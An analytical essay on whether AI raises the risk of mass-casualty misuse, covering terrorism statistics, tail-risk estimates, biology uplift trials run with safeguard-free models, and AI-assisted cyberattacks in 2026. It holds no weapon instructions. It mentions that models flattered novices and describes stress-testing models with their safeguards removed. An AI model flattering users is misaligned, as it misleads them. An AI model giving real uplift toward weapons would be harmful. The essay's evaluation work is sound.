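Terrorism databases record thousands of attacks, far more than the handful of weapons programmes that historians can study. People who find these numbers reassuring argue that for decades ordinary people have been able to kill dozens of strangers without special knowledge, yet hardly any have done so. They conclude that something other than a lack of intelligence must hold people back, and that wider access to AI would not remove that restraint.

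This argument is good for acts that many people can already carry out. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because hardly anyone has ever been able to cause one, and people who couldn't have caused one weren't showing restraint. The argument's strength also depends on why attacks are rare.

### Rival explanations

Schneier wrote *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* in 2010, days after a car bomb failed to go off in Times Square. He thinks there are very few terrorists. He also says that plots are harder than films suggest, because conspirators fall out, make mistakes and get arrested, and that small attacks didn't impress the allies whose support al-Qaeda wanted. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, explains the shortage of terrorists by saying that most people are busy and don't want to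 do terrorism.

Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that terrorists are too incompetent at killing for it to be their main goal. Most attacks kill few people or none, and groups with money and years to prepare often do worse than one person acting on impulse. Gwern reasons that terrorists would have improved if they cared mainly about killing, so they must care more about something else, such as spectacle or comradeship. That inference is convincing where a more destructive method was obvious and easy, but not where it required expertise the group lacked. An AI could correct bad planning but would not by itself make anyone want to kill more people, so it matters whether attacks kill few people because terrorists lack skill or because they have other goals.

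Olvera argues in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biological weapons are hard to control and slow to make, so people with almost any practical aim choose something else. She thinks AI does not yet change that choice, because it makes the alternatives easier too. But her argument doesn't cover someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. A person who wanted to wipe out humanity might also see no point in a small attack, and so would not appear in the statistics until a very large one became possible.

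| Why attacks are rare | What cheap expertise would change |
|---|---|
| Few people want mass death | Little, unless some of those few lacked only the skill |
| Terrorists have other aims | Little, apart from more attacks of the usual kinds |
| Terrorists plan badly | Attacks would become deadlier |
| Skilled people seldom want to kill | People who had only the motive would start to attack |
| Police and others foil plots | It depends on whether AI helps plotters hide more than it helps others find them |

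Several of these explanations can be true at once, and all of them predict few attacks so far. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, tells Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to know whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

### Do skill and motive exclude each other?

Amodei suggests that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause a biological catastrophe today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the necessary skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability.

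The large number of trained biologists who have never carried out an attack fits this view. American universities awarded 9,700 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences in 2024, and about 97,500 from 2014 to 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*, the US government's official count. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. These totals overstate how many people could have carried out an attack, though, because they include ecologists, neuroscientists and many others whose training has little to do with weapons.

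Research on engineers points the other way. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, found that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as their share of university students would suggest. They listed 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world and could establish what 178 of them had studied. Seventy-eight of those (44 per cent) had studied engineering, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in the same countries. The pattern depended on ideology, since left-wing militants in Europe and Latin America were often graduates too but almost never engineers.

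Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups sought out engineers for their technical skill. They think a combination of mindset and frustrated career hopes is a more plausible explanation for the engineers' presence.

Amodei's answer to findings of this kind is that if a successful attack takes high ability, the people who succeed will be able, even if most able people have no wish to attack anyone. This could explain why successful attackers are well educated. It doesn't explain the high share of engineers, because Gambetta and Hertog counted members of violent groups whether or not they had carried out a successful attack. Still, an engineering degree doesn't teach mass killing, and people can join a militant group without wanting millions of people dead, so the finding shows only that a technical education does not reliably keep people out of political violence.

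Amodei's fear doesn't depend on a negative correlation between skill and motive. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death, that one in 10,000 has the skill, and that the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, 8,000 have the motive, but on average fewer than one has both. Even if skilled people were four times as likely as others to have the motive, only about three people would have both. If AI gave everyone the skill, all 8,000 would have both.

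Amodei thinks the best objection is that people with the motive might not use their new ability. A project lasting months takes more patience than most disturbed people have. Mass murderers also tend to copy one another. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology caused the change. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because such patterns can change for no reason and because ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 2001, will spend a long time preparing. He doubts that an attack would happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but he considers the risk serious across millions of people over a few years. He doesn't estimate how many people have the motive, though his conclusion depends heavily on that number.

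### How many people could do it now?

Olvera reports two experts' rough estimates of how many Americans have the resources and expertise to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as many with industry included. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute put the number at 40 to 70. Even without industry, Sharkey's estimate is 86 to 250 times Montague's. They disagreed mainly about how difficult the work is and how easily someone could hide it.

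Their disagreement affects what anyone can learn from the absence of attacks. Suppose a group of people able to carry out an attack goes ten years without one. If the group has 10,000 members, that is 100,000 person-years without an attack, which is strong evidence that such people rarely want to attack. If it has 50 members, that is only 500 person-years. Even if each member had a one in a thousand chance of attacking in any year, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no attack in the decade.

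If the number of people capable of a mass attack is as small as Montague's, that is therefore good news about the present, but the rarity of attacks is little evidence of what would happen if AI gave a million people the same ability. With Sharkey's larger number, the present is more dangerous than it looks, but the restraint of so many capable people is a better reason to hope that most newly capable people would also be harmless. An argument for reassurance can't rely on both a small number of capable people and strong evidence of restraint, because that evidence requires a large number.

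### Heavy tails

Counting attacks is not enough to measure the harm they do, because their sizes vary so much. A terrorist attack can kill a hundred times as many people as a typical one. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this, a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. The sizes of attacks with at least ten deaths fit a power law, in which the chance of an attack killing x people or more is proportional to

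x^(−1.4).

On this curve, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Frequency declines slowly enough that the deadliest tenth of these attacks causes about half of their deaths.

Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. They used a figure of 2,749 deaths in New York, whereas the next largest attack in the data, in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people. They removed the 2001 attack, fitted the curve to the rest, and found that any given deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being at least as large. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one such attack was

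1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 0.30.

Two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 11 and 19 per cent, and a more flexible version of the power law gave 35. None of these probabilities is low enough to make the attack a freak event. Using only attacks from before 2001 gave a similar result, so an analyst in the 1990s could already have seen that the worst attack so far was a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

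They also forecast the chance of another attack this large between 2012 and 2021. It was 19 to 46 per cent if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400, and 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000. No terrorist attack that large took place in those years, which was the more likely outcome in the first two scenarios, but one decade is too little data to tell which curve is right.

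A catastrophe would be far outside the range of these data. If the power law held up to a million deaths and there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of an attack that size would be about 1 in 60,000 a year. The rival curves fall faster and would give a much lower chance. But all of these curves mainly describe attacks with explosives, fire and guns. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, so the data contain little information about how deadly they could become.

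The database includes only attacks that nobody prevented, so the historical rate already reflects past policing and would underestimate future attacks if prevention lapsed. The method also treats attacks as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduces the published debate on the study, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard themselves consider it unlikely to hold in the long term, because technology and other conditions change.

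### What quiet years can prove

No terrorist attack has ever killed a million people. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much reassurance such a record can give. If the chance of an event is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes so long a quiet spell only 5 per cent likely:

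(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound.

Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the annual risk. If the risk were that high, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one event in the next ten years. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 years without an event, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000. The true risk may be far below the bound, but believing that requires a reason other than the absence of events.

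Even this modest result holds only if the yearly chance stays the same. If an invention made last year changed that chance, 299 of the last 300 safe years would be evidence only about the risk before the invention.

### Are biological risks exaggerated?

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that by 2100 an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His figure for natural pandemics is only 1 in 10,000, partly because humanity and similar species have survived so long. He argues that this record rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1 per cent a century. The rule of three gives the same bound if *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, but there is no comparable record for engineered pandemics.

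Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects that Ord hardly argues for the figure of 1 in 30. Ord describes laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme, the spread of amateur biology and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they show anyone will soon be able to end humanity. He also thinks Ord overemphasises the size of the Soviet programme and leaves out how far it fell short of a useful weapon. A thousand-page report for the US government on risky pathogen research never mentioned existential risk, and its worst case was 80 million deaths. Thorstad says that even the most favourable published estimate based on a power law is orders of magnitude below Ord's. Ord also asks what will happen once groups like Aum can create a global pandemic, but Thorstad does not count this question as an argument.

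This is a fair criticism of the number, but showing that a high estimate is poorly supported does not show that the risk is low. Thorstad's argument is also about existential catastrophe, so someone could accept all of it and still be very worried about misuse that killed millions.

One reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the years up to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023. Nobody could have direct evidence of that yet, so its absence is not reassuring. Another reader answered that trends still provide some evidence. Researchers could check, for example, whether laboratory accidents became more common as reading DNA became cheaper, and extend the trend. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so better technology need not raise the risk overall.

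The past rate of mass attacks is a poor guide to the future once its causes change, but AI might change only some of them. If attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wants mass death, the past rate could remain a fair guide even with very capable AI.

New statistics would settle the matter only slowly. Suppose AI raised the risk of a catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would fall only from 99 to 90 per cent, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the risk had stayed low.

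## Controlled experiments: does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Researchers can test by experiment how much AI helps people with a task, even though they can't rerun Aum Shinrikyo's history with better advice. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group an AI and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set both the same task. The improvement from the AI's help is called uplift, and the experiment is called an uplift trial.

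An uplift trial in a working laboratory is the most direct test of the claim that novices lack practice rather than information. If the claim is true, even an excellent source of information should hardly help them. A written exam can't test the claim because it involves no laboratory work.

A trial that finds no difference doesn't prove the claim, though. The AI's advice may have been wrong, the novices may have asked poor questions, or so few people may have succeeded that the trial couldn't detect a real difference. All three possibilities matter when interpreting the largest trial so far.

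### A test that experts fail

By 2025, AI models were answering questions about laboratory work better than most specialists. That spring, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems designed to test hands-on knowledge and to be difficult for expert virologists even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts on questions that, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, were in the experts' own specialties.

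Jasper Götting, one of the SecureBio researchers, told Transformer that the result shocked the team at first. He came to think that people may call such knowledge tacit because they, unlike an AI, can't hold so many scattered pieces of information in their heads without tying them to years of experience. If he is right, some of what looks like skill is information that nobody had collected.

But experts wrote the questions in precise technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then carry out the advice, and the test doesn't cover any of these steps.

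### The Active Site trial

The nonprofit research group Active Site ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 to find out whether such scores translate into laboratory success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

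The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Of the 153, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. They could then attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

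Five harmless tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher. They had to work out which supplies they needed, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

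The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and forecasters they consulted had expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is still evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable laboratory workers. If AI had made half of the 77 novices competent, about 38 would have finished the core tasks, but only 4 did. The true success rate for similar people using those models for eight weeks is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent.

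### Gains along the way

In the secondary results, the AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis included all participants. The clearest gap was in growing cells and keeping them alive, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 6 per cent of the time.

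Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the other group succeeded at that task. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. The result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is weaker than it looks. Excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created, and the researchers compared several tasks in more than one way, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance. The AI group also succeeded at the task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

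More than half of the beginners in the internet group managed to grow cells with neither a mentor nor an AI. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. For this skill, at least, the need for personal teaching was a smaller obstacle than they had supposed.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. In 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because somebody who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones, but it does suggest that AI helped people get started and get further before they failed.

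To get a better estimate from the small numbers, the researchers combined all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Because the team did this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding. Hong and colleagues describe the benefit as modest.

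Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to learn from text. Participants who used the AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never sent it a picture of their work.

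This evidence could mean that practice is the barrier, or equally that the models of 2025 were poor advisers. The published success rates alone don't show which.

### Wrong advice

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tried to separate the two explanations by reading the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on one of the core tasks, the only one of the five on which the internet group had done slightly better. Before any manual work, participants had to make a choice they could work out entirely on a computer, and then pick a suitable method. An AI should be able to help with both decisions.

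Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but it included anyone whose request contained the right items, even if they had also asked for several wrong ones. Because only 12 went on to succeed, that count made it look as if most people knew what to do but failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks record what people actually used in their last attempt.

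| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choice | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | Up to 41% (12 of 29) |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had therefore made a planning mistake that ruled out success, however well they did the lab work. The other 17 had the right plan and still failed. Lab work was still an obstacle, but for most of those who failed it was not the only one, and better advice could have corrected their plans.

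If all 60 had started with the right choice and the right method, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who got the plan right were probably more careful or more able, and so more likely to do well at the bench too. Nobody can know how many of the 31 would have failed later for some other reason.

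The post hoc analysis has other weaknesses. It covers one task, which Rodriguez and colleagues selected because they expected AI to be useful there and could check the answers. They classified people by their final attempt, although some might have made a better choice earlier. Wrong choices also don't always come from wrong advice, since people sometimes misread good advice or leave out information the AI needs. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect answers. But the internet group had to make the same choice without AI, and Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. This suggests that the AI failed to help with the choice more than that it misled people.

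In the reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues also compare the models of mid-2025 with those of 2026. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they handle badly written questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, because both improvements address problems the participants had. But the comparison is evidence about the quality of the advice, and the Virology Capabilities Test had already provided impressive evidence of that kind before the 2025 trial found less uplift than it suggested. Only a trial with newer models can show how much the better advice helps novices in the laboratory.

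### Larger gains on paper

Trials find much more uplift when the work is done on a computer or on paper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

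The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. Whether the low accuracy or the roughly threefold improvement matters more depends on the use. Someone who needs ten correct answers in a row will almost certainly fail at 17 per cent accuracy, but the improvement saves a great deal of work for someone who can check each answer and try again.

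Zhang also found that the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. The novices limited the benefit by asking the wrong questions or overruling good answers. Some of this gap may close as people get used to AI, or as models become better at inferring what a confused user needs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54 per cent of the AI group had.

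AISI adds that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding appears to conflict with the Active Site trial, in which heavier use made no clear difference. However, AISI gives no numbers and doesn't say how people without AI did, so readers can't tell how much the AI helped. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because keen participants both ask more questions and work more carefully.

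In 2025 Anthropic ran its own trial, giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute lists no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

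Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls their performance "significantly greater" than that of people with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections. With such small groups, one or two unusually able people could have changed the ratio considerably. A plan's score also doesn't measure its chance of success, because someone can get most of the marks and still make one mistake that would ruin the project, as a single wrong choice ruined the efforts of 27 people in the Active Site trial.

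Results on paper and in the laboratory differ partly because they are scored differently. Graders can give credit for a plan that is half right, while a laboratory task with several steps usually counts as a success only if every step works. In the Active Site study, the AI group was ahead on nearly all the small steps but did no better on the complete sequence.

A RAND trial of computer attacks had a similar problem with complete sequences, though it involved no laboratory work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes how 157 participants of varying skill, half of them using AI, attempted three attacks from start to finish. AI's effect was mostly not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed at the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial couldn't measure how much closer one group came to succeeding at them.

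### What has changed since 2025

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but that it can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, in the same way.

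These judgements are less reassuring than the 2025 trial, but they don't measure how many novices would succeed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help, but it says it is uncertain, and a developer deciding which safeguards to apply has good reason to assume the worst when results are unclear.

Much of the newest research tests AI models without a human partner. SecureBio has reported that an unreleased model outscored all of its human experts, although the model's results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tests are no longer very informative about what new models can do. They find that recent gains are mostly on difficult problems, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

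In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in interpreting messy, everyday laboratory data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. Such tests are quick to repeat for every new model, whereas the Active Site trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later. But a simulation leaves out spilled samples and unfamiliar equipment, which are the difficulties a laboratory trial is meant to measure.

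### What a laboratory trial leaves out

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Georgetown researcher Steph Batalis recommends asking what researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims that supports. The Active Site team measured whether novices could finish set tasks in eight weeks, in a borrowed laboratory, with the AI of mid-2025. Someone planning mass harm would face several different conditions, some of which would make the work easier and others harder.

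Some of the differences made the trial easier than a real project. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to hide their work. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. So even a high success rate would not have shown that the same people could set up a laboratory in secret and complete a project there.

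Other differences make the trial harder than a real attempt. Participants worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study the subject in the evenings. They also had to stop after eight weeks, when some may have been close to succeeding. A determined person could continue for years. Researchers also can't recruit people who intend mass harm, so they can't learn whether such people would be more persistent than paid volunteers or, as Amodei hopes, less persistent.

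A trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone with years of training, though such a person also has less to learn. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people with AI than about beginners. When Google and Anthropic asked specialists to probe newer models for dangerous help, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Experts can spot and ignore wrong answers, which many people in the Active Site trial evidently could not do.

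Trials of this size can also miss rare successes, which could matter most for catastrophe. Suppose that AI raised a novice's chance of completing a much harder project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. There would be a 46 per cent chance that none of 77 people with AI succeeded, and in that case the researchers would probably record complete failure in both groups, despite a hundredfold uplift. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 10.

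## Observed misuse: cyberattacks, where failed attempts cost little

Trials measure what volunteers can do with an AI's help, whereas records of actual misuse cover people who intend harm. By far the most complete of these records are about cyberattacks.

Cyberattacks make a useful comparison because they avoid most of the obstacles that hold back physical projects. An intruder can try thousands of targets in a day and often learn within seconds whether an attempt worked. A failed attempt sets the intruder back very little, and the police seldom catch anyone for it, especially across borders. If slow tests and serious setbacks restrain other kinds of harm, AI misuse should grow first in computer crime, where Luuk considers his own argument weakest.

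### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC had expected most threat groups to adapt existing models in this way.

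None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and that AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, yet also calls them "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true, because an attacker who can try known techniques on many more systems will find more that are vulnerable.

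Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table uses the commission's preliminary counts, as given in *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026).

| Period | Reported breaches | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

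The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file reports. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI. But a rise from 7 to 52 a day is too large to dismiss as random variation.

As with terrorist attacks, a count of breaches is a poor measure of the harm, because their sizes varied enormously. Of the 830 breaches in October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, while four affected more than 10 million each. Those four account for at least 40 million of the people affected, and the 588 smaller ones for at most 59 million.

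*Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) cites experts who say that AI agents and open-source tools help foreign criminals overcome the Japanese language barrier and exploit outdated systems. The language had protected companies by accident, and only as long as fluent Japanese was hard for foreign criminals to obtain.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting organisations around the world since at least October. The targets were in several sectors that the FBI classes as critical infrastructure, a category that includes government and law enforcement as well as power stations. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

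The lack of arrests makes detection a much weaker deterrent for cyberattackers than for people running physical weapons projects. The NCSC says AI-driven attacks are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, although future tools may be stealthier. But an intruder in another country who sets off an alarm may lose access to one target and move on to the next. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a police raid.

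### The rush to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after AI-assisted audits, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws let attackers run their own code on a website's server, so a race began between people installing the fixes and attackers trying to break in first.

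By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws were more complicated to exploit than expected. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026), experts say that most of the published demonstrations worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

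Some attacks then succeeded. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed exploitation on 26 October, though the extent was unclear. Three days later, one security company had counted at least six successful attacks. Another claimed that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government, as Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. But in late October nobody had reported the mass exploitation that many people feared, a finding also in the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

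Dividing the six successes by the millions of attempts doesn't give a reliable success rate, however reassuringly low, because different companies counted them in different ways. It is also unclear from this episode how much the low number of successes was due to the flaws being hard to use and how much to quick repairs. It was luck that the flaws were hard to use, and people will have to repeat the considerable work of making quick repairs when the next flaw appears.

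Efforts to defend against attacks also caused damage. Japan's banks went offline during the scare. Johnson reports that outages in the United States that autumn seem to have resulted partly from organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of those outages to technical faults rather than attacks. Counting only break-ins would therefore miss some of the damage, though treating every outage as an attack would overestimate the attackers' success.

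### What the records miss

The security company Sophos reported a successful attack on PHP and then withdrew the report, saying it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. The mistake lasted hours because many other companies were watching the same flaw, but a similar mistake about an obscure target could last much longer.

The most obvious gap in the data is undetected misuse. Statistics omit thieves who copy data without leaving a trace, and the most skilled attackers are the most likely to do this, so known cases overrepresent clumsy attackers. Greater attention, by contrast, makes misuse appear to grow faster than it does, because an agency that starts looking for AI-assisted attacks will find some that it would previously have missed.

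Official statements can also be hard to reconcile. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, released an annual report that warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. The evidence may have taken weeks to arrive, or the two statements may measure different things. Either way, the NCSC has unusually good information and still took most of the autumn to report the change publicly.

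It is often uncertain both who carried out an attack and whether AI made a difference. To the victim, a person with good conventional tools can look much like an AI agent, and a criminal who uses AI to write one email has not carried out an AI-driven attack in any important sense. Custom-made software, which analysts told Johnson they now see more often, also makes the culprits harder to identify.

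Many of the people who describe the threat have a stake in how others see it. Tom Kellermann, who attributes many of the Japanese attacks to Russian-speaking criminal groups, is an executive at a company that sells protection. Agencies want organisations to install updates and governments to fund cybersecurity. AI companies may want to look vigilant without making their products look dangerous. Victims often prefer to say nothing. These interests don't make the reports false, but Japan's compulsory reports, which show the same rise, are better evidence than a security company's account of its own customers.

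### More attacks, but no catastrophe

The attacks of autumn 2026 stole data, interrupted services and cost money, but no known attack among them killed people on anything close to a catastrophic scale. There are several possible reasons, with different implications for the future.

Attackers may not want mass death. Criminals want money and spies want information, and a catastrophe would bring them little of either. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, although it will probably make them faster and more efficient. Earlier in 2026, the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and traced most of them to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Governments have more reason than a lone fanatic to fear retaliation.

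Damage to computers is also often reversible, since an organisation with good backups can restore its files. To kill very many people, an attack would have to do lasting physical harm, such as cutting off essential services over a wide area for a long time while engineers worked to restore them. This is much harder than stealing a customer list, and skill at stealing data is weak evidence that an attacker could do it.

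Another protection is that an attacker usually has to break into each organisation separately, because organisations run different systems. Shared software and cloud providers weaken this protection, as the PHP flaws and the Japanese breaches illustrate.

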